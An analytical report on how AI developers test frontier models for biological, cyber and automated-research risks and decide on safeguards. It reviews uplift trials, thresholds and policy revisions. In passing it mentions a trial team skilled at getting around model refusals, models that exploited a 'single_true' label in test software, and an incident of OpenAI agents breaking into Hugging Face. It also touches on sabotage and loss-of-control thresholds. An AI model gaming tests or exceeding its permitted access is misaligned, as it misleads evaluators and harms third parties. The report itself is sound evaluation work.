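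The footnote allows a rough estimate of that upper end. If it refers to the biologists' 0.88 points, the standard error must have been below about 0.52. The 95% interval could then not extend beyond about 1.9 points, so the trial would rule out a gain of two points out of ten. But OpenAI acknowledged that nobody yet knew how large a gain would be dangerous.

### Teams of pretend attackers

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) used teams instead of individuals. The study, done for the research organisation RAND, tested two models available in summer 2023. Twelve teams of three played attackers, such as a doomsday cult, and had seven weeks to plan a biological attack. For each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two also had a model. Experts in biology and security scored the feasibility of each plan from 1 to 9.

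Plans written with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than plans written without one, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.64). A 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the published team scores, runs from about −1.2 to +0.8. The teams without a model averaged 3.5, so even a gain of 0.8 would have raised the average only to 4.3. On RAND's scale, a plan that scores 4 still has multiple flaws, and a satisfactory plan needs at least a 7. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that these models did not turn typical plans into workable ones. It could easily have missed a smaller benefit, or a large benefit to an unusual team.

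The interval is wide partly because the teams differed so much. Mouton and colleagues added two teams that knew little about biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last of the 15. Another added team, skilled at getting around models' refusals, scored highest. The researchers attributed its success to careful reading of scientific papers. The graders also didn't discuss this team's plan, a step that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average.

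One of the two models refused so many questions that its users went back to ordinary searches. The trial therefore measured the models' refusals as well as their abilities, so it is weaker evidence of what an attacker could do with an unrestricted model.

Mouton and colleagues warned that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful to an attacker. But RAND concluded, as quoted by Walsh (2024), that language models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack". Walsh considers this an overstatement because the trial tested only planning. The conclusion also treats a result that was not statistically significant as evidence of no effect. In December 2025 RAND published a very different assessment of newer models, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, in which Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that flawed safety assessments may be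 creating a false sense of security.

### A large effect that was still inconclusive

Anthropic's first trials also found no clear uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such trials, lists a 2024 test of Claude 3 with 30 experts that found no significant uplift. Anthropic also ran a laboratory pilot with eight people that year. According to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), the pilot found no sign of uplift, but all participants, with or without Claude, did surprisingly well on the basic tasks. That left little room for a model to help, and Anthropic concluded that the pilot was not strong evidence either way.

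In 2025 Anthropic measured a much larger effect. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet averaged 25%, those who also had Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and those with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic divides the assisted score by the unassisted one, which gives uplift factors of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Every participant still made at least one critical error.

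In its threat analysis, Anthropic treated a factor of 5 or more as a significant added risk and a factor of 2.8 or less as acceptable. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to the limit to rule out danger. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company released the model with stronger safeguards as a precaution.

The small group sizes support this caution. Anthropic reports the scores as 25% ± 13% and 63% ± 13% without explaining the ±. The 95% interval for the uplift factor is roughly 1.8 to 3.6 if the ± is the standard deviation among nine people per group, 1.4 to 4.4 if it is a 95% margin of error, and 0.8 to 7.6 if it is the standard error. Only the widest interval includes 5, but all three extend beyond 2.8, so the trial alone could not show that the uplift was acceptable.

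The upper limit, a factor of 5, also turned out to be impossible to reach, so choosing it in advance could not protect against wishful thinking. No plan can score more than 100%, and the group without a model averaged 25%, so the largest possible factor was 4. Anthropic also offered an alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was out of reach too, because the largest possible average gain was 75 points.

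### Eight weeks at the bench

Written plans leave out the laboratory work, where many experts expect novices to fail. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial that tested that expectation. The research group Active Site ran the trial. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, and Anthropic was a co-sponsor.

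For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone in four-hour sessions. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. Participants had to find suitable methods and choose their own materials. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

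Four of the 77 people with AI models succeeded, compared with five of the 76 without. The table shows this result beside three others. A ratio above 1 means that people with models did better. The intervals for growing cells are approximate and were calculated from the published counts.

| Outcome | With models | Without models | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |
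| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.97–1.60 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | 1.02–1.60 |
| Typical task, Bayesian estimate | – | – | 1.42 | 0.74–2.62 |

Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish. They planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, which would have given the trial a 90% chance of a significant result. At the success rate they saw among people without models, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

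The Bayesian estimate pools all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence, on the assumption that models help to a related degree with each. The many successes at growing cells therefore inform the estimate for tasks that hardly anyone completed. The analysis gives an 85.5% probability that models help with a typical task of this kind. Hong and colleagues chose it after the trial because so few people had finished, and its reliability depends on the assumption that the tasks are related.

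People with models also did better on other measures. They succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. When the researchers split four of the tasks into 22 steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Anyone who fails an early step cannot complete the later ones, so the 21 results are not independent and are weaker evidence than they seem. But counting only the people who finish within eight weeks would miss novices who get further in that time and might finish in sixteen.

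In Active Site's trial, the gain in growing cells was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, with a p-value of 0.025. Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing four separate tasks, on the grounds that each involves a different skill. A Bonferroni correction would have lowered the significance threshold to 0.0125, and the gain would not have been significant. OpenAI made the correction in its own study and reported no significant effect, so the two conclusions reflect different statistical policies as well as different results.

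Hong and colleagues conclude that the models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures but brought a modest benefit. The main result does not on its own rule out a substantial increase, because its interval extends to 2.62. They also acknowledge that having so few successes makes this result less informative.

Later papers have mostly described the result carefully. *BioTIER* (2026) reports no significant overall uplift and notes that widespread failure in both groups weakened the test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) says that controlled studies found "limited evidence" of a substantial increase in threat-related ability. That is accurate, but a reader could easily misread it as evidence that the increase is small.

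### Two conclusions from the same interval

Suppose a safety group would be alarmed if a model doubled novices' chance of completing the three core tasks. The interval of 0.24 to 2.62 includes 1, so one member reports no significant uplift. It also includes 2, so another member reports that the trial has not ruled out a large uplift, and both are correct. At the upper end of the interval, the success rate would rise from 6.6% to about 17%.

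The trial's result is about 0.39 times as likely if the model doubled the success rate as it is if the model had no effect (a likelihood ratio of 0.39). If the group considered those two possibilities equally likely before the trial, it should now put the chance of a doubling at about 28%. The trial therefore gives the group some reassurance, but not nearly enough to rule out a doubling.

Their conclusion also depends on whether they express the effect as a difference or a ratio. The success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with models, with an interval from roughly −10 to +7 points. That excludes the 21.6-point gain that Active Site had planned for, but the trial does not exclude the ratio of 2.15 that the same plan implied. Real attackers face a longer and harder process and presumably succeed less often than these volunteers. Nobody knows whether the ratio or the difference is the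 better guide to how much a model would help them.

To rule out a doubling of the success rate, the researchers would need a larger trial or an easier task. If models have no effect and 6.6% of people succeed without them, a trial needs about 460 people in each group for an 80% chance that the interval for the ratio of success rates ends below 2. If 18.8% succeed without help, about 140 per group are enough. An easier task makes a null result more informative, but it resembles a real attack less closely.

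### Later trials

People gain much more from models when the work stays on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high for novices with models as for those with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.4 times. The trial had only 57 participants, about a third as many as Active Site's, but its interval lies entirely above 1 because the effect was so large.

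The two trials used models of the same generation, so their different results probably reflect the tasks more than the models. In a long virology exercise in the computer-based trial, the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper, and people with models did no better than people without them (0.534 against 0.582). The researchers suspect that a model would have helped most with searching the literature, which the paper made unnecessary.

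Newer models have continued to do well in trials based on written plans. *RSP Evaluations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a virology planning trial in which people averaged 0.27 without the model and up to 0.68 with it. The uplift factor was about 2.5, almost the same as Opus 4's in the earlier trial. But participants averaged 4.3 critical errors with Mythos Preview, compared with 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6. A developer that tracked only the uplift factor might see little progress, even though the plans were becoming less likely to fail.

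The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) from Reflection, an AI developer, describes a small trial to find out whether its Beam model would add to the risk from models already available. Volunteers planned the reconstruction of a virus with either Beam or Kimi K3, a Chinese model, without knowing which they had. The result was not statistically significant, and Reflection used it as one of several inputs to its assessment of the added risk.

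A small trial that finds no significant difference cannot show that Beam is no more helpful than Kimi K3. The comparison also does not measure how helpful the two models are in absolute terms. If Kimi K3 already gives novices substantial help, Beam could give just as much and the comparison would show no added help. The volunteers also had no laboratory access, though Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

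### Results that arrive late

Active Site's trial was already out of date when its results appeared. Participants had access to GPT-5 for roughly the last two weeks of the trial and to Claude Opus 4.1 for the last few days. They finished in August 2025, and the paper came out in February 2026. By then, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6.

Much of this delay is hard to avoid. Cells take days to grow, novices need time to learn from their mistakes, and graders have to assess samples without knowing whose they are. A larger trial would narrow the interval, but it needs more volunteers and laboratory space, which can add to the delay. OpenAI also found its much shorter trial expensive, and kept it small partly to limit how many people learned dangerous information. Such trials are therefore rare. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven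 developers, Anthropic, with such a trial. It listed none for OpenAI, whose GPT-4 study was by then eighteen months old.

The delay weakens null results more than positive findings. If the models of mid-2025 had clearly helped novices produce a virus, their successors would very probably help at least as much, and the finding would remain a reason for concern. But a null result may not apply to newer models, because they may have gained the missing ability. Anthropic found a large effect in its planning trials in 2025. It noted that a 2023 experiment with a similar design had found no significant difference, and attributed the change to better models.

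Novices might also get more help from the same models with more practice. In Active Site's trial, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded an image for analysis, and participants often failed to get correct DNA sequences from the models. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

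Developers can still use an old trial if they run the same quick tests on the models used in it and on a new model. The old null result remains a reasonable guide if the new model scores about the same, but not if it scores much higher. Results from participants who worked without a model stay useful for longer. Active Site now knows that more than half of novices can learn to grow human cells using the internet alone, and that very few can complete all three core tasks, so the next trial can be planned around realistic success rates.

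## What finding makes a developer add safeguards?

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it did not know whether the model could significantly help someone make a biological weapon. It added stronger protections because its policy required them unless the company could show that the model was well below the danger level. OpenAI's policy has no such rule, and Google DeepMind's relies on an early warning. In practice, all three companies have added protections to models that nobody had shown to be dangerous.

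### Anthropic's rule for doubtful cases

Anthropic's May 2025 policy set its main biological threshold at the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A science undergraduate would have such a background. Models below the threshold needed only baseline protections, such as training to refuse dangerous requests. Models above it needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections meant to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and stop criminals or terrorists from stealing the model's weights.

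To keep a new model on baseline protections, Anthropic had to make a convincing case that it had identified the most likely threats, and its tests had to provide strong evidence that the model lacked the skills those threats required. Researchers with the resources of a realistic attacker had to try to elicit those skills from versions of the model without refusal training. The company also had to forecast whether further training or better elicitation would improve the model's results before the next round of tests.

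If Anthropic could not make this case, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. It acknowledged in a footnote that it might have to do so for a long time with models that had not been shown to be close to the threshold. It also had to rule out that the model had crossed the next threshold up, which concerned substantial help to state weapons programmes.

Opus 4's predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the biological threshold, though it had improved on some tasks related to weapons. After that launch, Anthropic decided to add safeguards to its next, most advanced model in any case, partly to gain experience with them before they were needed. Opus 4 then did clearly better on some of the tasks. Anthropic reports that some outside testers found its performance qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. In the planning trial, its uplift factor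 was close to the limit Anthropic considered acceptable. Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside it, improved more modestly and kept the baseline protections.

Anthropic described its decision as proactive and noted that its policy allowed a higher standard than it was sure the model needed. But it also said it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, which made the protections compulsory under its own rule. Anthropic would therefore have to change its policy or make the full case for safety before dropping them, whereas it could drop a voluntary precaution if it became expensive.

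### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release for a model at the High level, and also during development for one at the Critical level. The company's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has reached either level. OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to reach one of these levels, but has no rule for treating a model as having reached it when doubt remains.

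OpenAI has often taken precautions without a definitive finding. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could carry out tasks on a computer, as High capability in biology, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model it treated as High capability in cybersecurity, again as a precaution.

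Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses an earlier trigger. For each critical capability level, the company sets an alert threshold. A test result at that threshold suggests that a model could reach the critical level before the next round of tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025. Google began testing more often and sped up its work on protections, though it did not conclude that the model had reached the critical level. Later that year, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for weapons of mass destruction, and Google released it with added protections while gathering more evidence. In September 2026, Google went further and temporarily withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public.

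| Policy | What the company has to establish | What happens if the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | That the model is well below the threshold | The company treats the model as having crossed it |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Whether it believes it has crossed the threshold, with reasons | No fixed rule |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Whether the model has crossed the threshold, judged on all the evidence | The Safety Advisory Group can order more research |
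| Google DeepMind | Whether the model has passed an alert threshold set below the critical level | The alert prompts more testing and preparation |

Anthropic removed its rule for doubtful cases when it rewrote its policy in 2026. It now plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help novices with known chemical or biological weapons. It also recommends that every developer make "a strong argument" that neither access to its models nor theft of their weights will make small groups significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This shifts attention from what the model can do to whether the safeguards work, so a developer with a very capable model and good filters could satisfy the recommendation without deciding exactly how capable the model was.

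Anthropic sets a lower threshold for sabotage by the models themselves. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, once it is "plausible" that they could carry out sabotage leading to a later catastrophe. Plausibility is much easier to establish than an actual ability to make weapons, so this threshold applies much earlier. In return, Anthropic accepts that the first safety argument may be fairly simple and rest mainly on what the model cannot do.

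### A precautionary "High" in 2026

OpenAI still classifies its models as High for biology as a precaution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests of the laboratory knowledge that OpenAI thinks novices lack. Astra refused some questions, so OpenAI also calculated an upper limit on its scores by counting every refusal as a correct answer.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
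|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory methods | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory methods | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts three of the four results as above the threshold and concludes that it should treat Astra as High. The third result passes only because OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers. That test has 60 questions, and the percentages correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 mistakes. Astra was right on 86% of the questions it answered. If it had done equally well on the 16 it refused, its score would also be about 86%, still above the threshold. Counting refusals as correct therefore probably did not change the result, unless Astra refused the questions it found hardest.

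The tests are a weaker basis for the classification. OpenAI thinks two of them, on unwritten know-how and unpublished methods, may be too easy to tell recent models apart, and it is considering retiring both. That would leave one result above its threshold and one below. Three of the four thresholds are roughly the score of a biologist who does better than 80% of other experts, and the fourth is the experts' consensus answer. None of the tests directly measures how much a novice would gain.

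OpenAI ruled out the Critical level for biology with less difficulty. A model reaches that level if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without human help. OpenAI ran four tests of biological prediction, such as which bat coronaviruses can enter the cells of which mammals, and Astra scored below the threshold on all four. It came closest when predicting whether altered versions of a harmless virus would assemble properly, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.529 on that test.

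These null results depend on provisional thresholds. OpenAI set the thresholds for the three newest tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to change them. It had also just retired two older tests. In one, the model had to pick from five proteins the only one that would bind to a target, without being told that there was only one. Some earlier versions of the model inferred that there was only one because a label in the test's software included "single_true".

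OpenAI therefore relied on imperfect tests for both decisions, imposing the High safeguards on the basis of three results above the threshold and avoiding the Critical ones on the basis of four results below it. Wrongly treating a model as High adds filters, but wrongly clearing it of Critical removes a reason to stop developing it. OpenAI's own framework treats test scores as a lower bound on ability, so by its reasoning the null results needed stronger support than the positive ones.

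### Why hacking gives clearer answers

OpenAI resolved a similar doubt about Astra's hacking ability in less than four weeks. Its framework puts a model at the Critical level if the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It tightened security, began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new requirements.

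On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and built an attack that ran commands on the user's computer when the browser opened a file. In a hardened operating system, it had combined several flaws to gain full control of the machine from an ordinary user account. It also found and used two unknown flaws during a benchmark built around 20 known ones.

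The testers watched the model do the dangerous thing on real software that they controlled. This is much stronger evidence than a quiz score, because they did not have to argue that a proxy task tracked the real one. Applying OpenAI's threshold still took some judgment, since it refers to "many" systems and the company's announcement describes successes against only a browser and an operating system. Nobody can run the equivalent test in biology, which is the main reason OpenAI's classifications there remain precautionary.

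OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for a halt to further development at the Critical level until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not specified any when it published the framework, and expected to update it before a model reached that level. When Astra reached it, OpenAI slowed development but did not stop it completely. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in some training and a longer hold on the largest planned run. OpenAI attributed the slowdown both to the evidence about Astra and to an incident in which its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It said the revision of its framework was still to come.

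OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September, having concluded that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. It therefore decided what safeguards a Critical model needed while it was preparing to release one. The safeguards were substantial. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a small group of testers initially had access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. But if OpenAI had written a standard in advance, outsiders could have checked whether the safeguards met it.

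### The Mythos Preview restriction

Anthropic acted on a strong positive finding in April 2026, when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of a sharp increase in the model's hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. This restriction went further than ASL-3, which allows a general release with filters.

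Anthropic made one of its most restrictive release decisions without a threshold for hacking. Its May 2025 policy listed cyber operations as a danger that needed further study, and mentioned tiered access and phased release as possible responses. The July 2026 version has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI and automated research, but still none for cyberattacks, so the policy does not explain the decision. A developer can evidently act on a strong finding without a threshold, but outsiders then have no prior commitment they can use to judge the restriction or its removal.

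Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found that Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The evidence was less clear on how much better it was at finding flaws in practice. An attacker needs to do both, though a skilled exploiter can use the many known flaws that users have not yet repaired.

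Epoch's review does not show that the restriction was a mistake. A real jump in one of the two skills could justify giving defenders a head start, and Anthropic also had private evidence. The seven-month lead roughly indicates how long a head start one company can provide if its competitors stay on trend. Anthropic later launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use on 9 June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

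### The zone of ambiguity

Before its models did well on biology tests, Anthropic expected that when a model crossed a threshold, it would protect that model and use the evidence to help persuade governments and competitors to act too. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that this had mostly not happened. One reason was the "zone of ambiguity", in which a model is clearly close to a threshold but it is unclear whether it has crossed it.

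Failing the quick biology tests is much stronger evidence that a model is safe than passing them is that it's dangerous. Suppose, with invented figures, that 98% of dangerous models would pass and so would 80% of acceptable ones. Failing would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.02/0.20, or 0.1, and would cut the odds of danger to a tenth. Passing would have a ratio of 0.98/0.80, or about 1.2, and would hardly change the odds. So when models began to pass, developers lost good evidence of safety but still had almost no new evidence of danger.

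Someone who initially put the chance of danger at 1% would now put it at about 1.2%. That is enough to justify a cheap and effective filter, which was worthwhile in the earlier example at odds of only 1 to 1,600. But it is unlikely to persuade a sceptical legislator to impose costs on every developer, and a competitor can point out that Anthropic itself has not concluded that its model is dangerous. Anthropic acknowledges that its uncertainty makes "a weak external case" for industry-wide action.

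Adding safeguards may also make it harder to learn whether the model would help an attacker. If nobody uses a protected model in an attack, the filters may have worked, or the model may have been little help anyway. Once the filters are in place, the company has less reason to pay for a large trial to find out which.

Anthropic blames two other obstacles for its change of policy. Governments, particularly the US federal government, had moved towards promoting AI instead of regulating it, and one company might be unable to provide the safeguards for more dangerous models. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". These obstacles would have remained even if the tests had given clear answers.

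A company in this position also benefits from calling the evidence ambiguous, because a clear positive finding would pressure it to adopt safeguards it cannot build. Anthropic considered a less conspicuous way to avoid that pressure, which was to define the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet. It rejected the idea because it would undermine the purpose of the policy.

### What would lift a safeguard?

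Anthropic reserved the right to remove Opus 4's extra protections if it concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. OpenAI also says that laboratory trials could change its classification of Astra. Neither company is known to have lifted a biological safeguard because of a reassuring result. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it had been working to improve its ASL-3 safeguards since introducing them.

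Anthropic's 2025 policy would have required the same case for lifting the protections as for not adding them. A trial with novices could have supplied much of the evidence, but only if it were several times larger than the eight-week laboratory trial.

Even a large trial would benefit the developer little, because by the time it cleared a model, a newer one would probably have replaced it. Several models share the same filters, so removing them from an old model would save little money and give attackers an unprotected model.

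Developers have a stronger motive to lift the newer cyber safeguards than the biology filters, because the cyber safeguards are more expensive to run and disrupt more legitimate work. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its new monitoring of training and internal use added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. It also warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including jobs unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic expected its biology filters to add only moderate computing costs and to block a narrow range of legitimate requests.

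When developers have relaxed safeguards, they have mostly replaced them with others. Anthropic exempts some organisations from parts of its biology filters after checking who they are and how they secure their systems. OpenAI planned to open Astra's advanced hacking abilities to more defenders through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. With Fable 5, Anthropic replaced limits on who could use the model with limits on what it would answer. These steps all depended on evidence about the users or the filters, which is easier to obtain, rather than on new evidence that the model was less dangerous than the company had feared.

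### Changing the thresholds

Critics of these policies worry that companies change the rules when a model is about to break them. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, points out that Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The 2026 rewrite replaced this with narrower promises. For models past its threshold for automated AI research, Anthropic will delay development until it can make a strong safety argument, provided it has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close behind. It will also delay development to match competitors' safeguards if it has strong evidence that all of them can show they have contained the risk.

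In 2025, Anthropic had to add protections if it was unsure about its own model, but under its newer promises it has no duty to delay if it is unsure about its competitors. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions for a delay apply. It defends the change by arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and safety researchers would lose access to the most advanced models.

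OpenAI also changed its policy to take account of competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one, and that it had previously refused to release anything above "medium risk". The old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so the change was smaller than it sounds. Before OpenAI lowers its safeguards, it must "rigorously confirm" that a competitor has released such a model without comparable ones, so they stay in place if it is unsure. It must also announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk and stay more protective than the competitor.

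On 14 May 2025, eight days before it launched Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that attackers were more likely to reach an unprotected model through a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal a model. This argument is reasonable for a biological threat involving many users, but it would have been more convincing a year earlier. The timing alone is weak evidence of bad faith, though, because companies now release models so often that almost any revision comes shortly before a release.

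Anthropic has also reworded its biological thresholds. The threshold for novices no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons, and it covers only chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". A model used to meet the higher threshold if it could substantially help a state programme with moderate resources. Since May 2026, a model meets it if it could replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to design and use a new weapon. Anthropic means specialists who number in the hundreds worldwide, and weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

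It is hard to tell whether this makes the higher threshold easier or harder to cross. The threshold now covers private groups as well as states, but a model that only speeds up a state's existing work may no longer count. The new wording at least gives evaluators a skill to compare with a model's, which "substantially uplift" did not.

Vague wording benefits a company because it rarely needs revising. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, AI Lab Watch observes that the High threshold for biology could mean enabling 0.01% of novices to create a threat or enabling all of them to do so. It also objects that the cyberattack threshold requires automation, when a model might enormously help human hackers long before it could replace them. The safeguards are vague too, and AI Lab Watch finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for protections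 against misuse.

The best argument for revising the thresholds is that the early ones were guesses. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own. In 2024 Anthropic decided that the level of ability it had specified did not require ASL-3 safeguards, and began treating it as a reason for further testing instead. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety margin between its models and the thresholds, because it did not think anyone could predict how large the margin should be. It stopped committing to particular tests in advance, arguing that tests chosen early could miss new dangers or raise false alarms.

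A company that could never correct such guesses would be stuck with bad rules. But when the FDA relaxed its standard for diabetes drugs, it had the results of many completed trials, while Anthropic relied mostly on its own judgment. Outsiders could assess such changes more easily if a company applied both the old and the new standard to its current models. OpenAI did something close to this when it reported Astra's results one last time on two biology tests it had retired. In its note on the May 2026 change, Anthropic explains that the new threshold better fits the threat it has in mind, but doesn't say whether any of its models would have crossed the old one.

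## What do developers rely on once new models pass the available tests?

Anthropic's models have passed the tests it once used to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research. The threshold reflects a worry that AI could speed up the development of better AI until people lost control of it. In 2024, Anthropic tested models on tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. A model that kept failing these tasks could hardly run a research project, so failure was a good reason to conclude that it hadn't reached the threshold.

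As with the quick biology tests, passing proves much less. A researcher also has to choose problems worth months of work and notice when a promising result is wrong, and an eight-hour task hardly tests either skill.

In March 2025 Anthropic split the threshold in two. A model would cross the lower one if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up the development of more powerful models. To decide whether Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had crossed the lower threshold, the company relied largely on staff surveys and its own judgement. In February 2026 it determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. But Anthropic acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

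### Asking the staff

Anthropic reported a survey of 16 employees in its system card for Opus 4.6. None of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools built around it.

If the 16 were a random sample, up to 17% of the staff could still have held the opposite view. A larger survey would narrow that range, but it would still measure only opinion. People who use a model every day know a lot about where it fails. But they may share a mistaken idea of what it could do with better tools, and they work for the company that wants to release it.

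Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from automated research as very low and judged Opus 4.6 to be far from able to automate the work fully. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report and found that the survey in it provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one, which can matter in a survey this small, especially when the headline result is that nobody said yes.

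METR would probably have rejected the "very low" rating on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the rating because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field of research. This null result from real use carries some weight because many customers would have liked to automate their research, though a customer that succeeded might not have disclosed it.

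METR's most important criticism was that Anthropic had overlooked a large speed-up in AI research before full automation. In a hypothetical project, researchers spend 60% of their time waiting for experiments to run and 40% on everything else. A model that makes everything else four times as fast would cut the project to 70% of its original length, so research would go about 1.4 times as fast. The researchers could truthfully answer in a survey that the model can't replace any of them. If asked about productivity instead, they might report a fourfold gain, which would greatly overstate the effect on the project.

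### Outside testers run out of hard tasks

METR had trouble finding hard enough tests too. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to set an upper limit on its ability. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR could not set an upper limit and said it would need more hard tasks to do so by testing alone.

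The remaining evidence of Mythos 5's limits came largely from how it went about its tasks. It sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it focused on the wrong measures of success. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Such faults are more relevant to a researcher's job than another solved coding problem, but they are harder to count, and testers might disagree about how serious they are.

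Three months later, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic to assess Mythos 5.1. Anthropic supplied the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview an employee who tracks AI's effect on research. METR ran only a few tests of its own, including a version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. This gave METR a wider range of evidence than it could have produced alone, but much less of it was independent of Anthropic.

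METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Measuring the pace of progress

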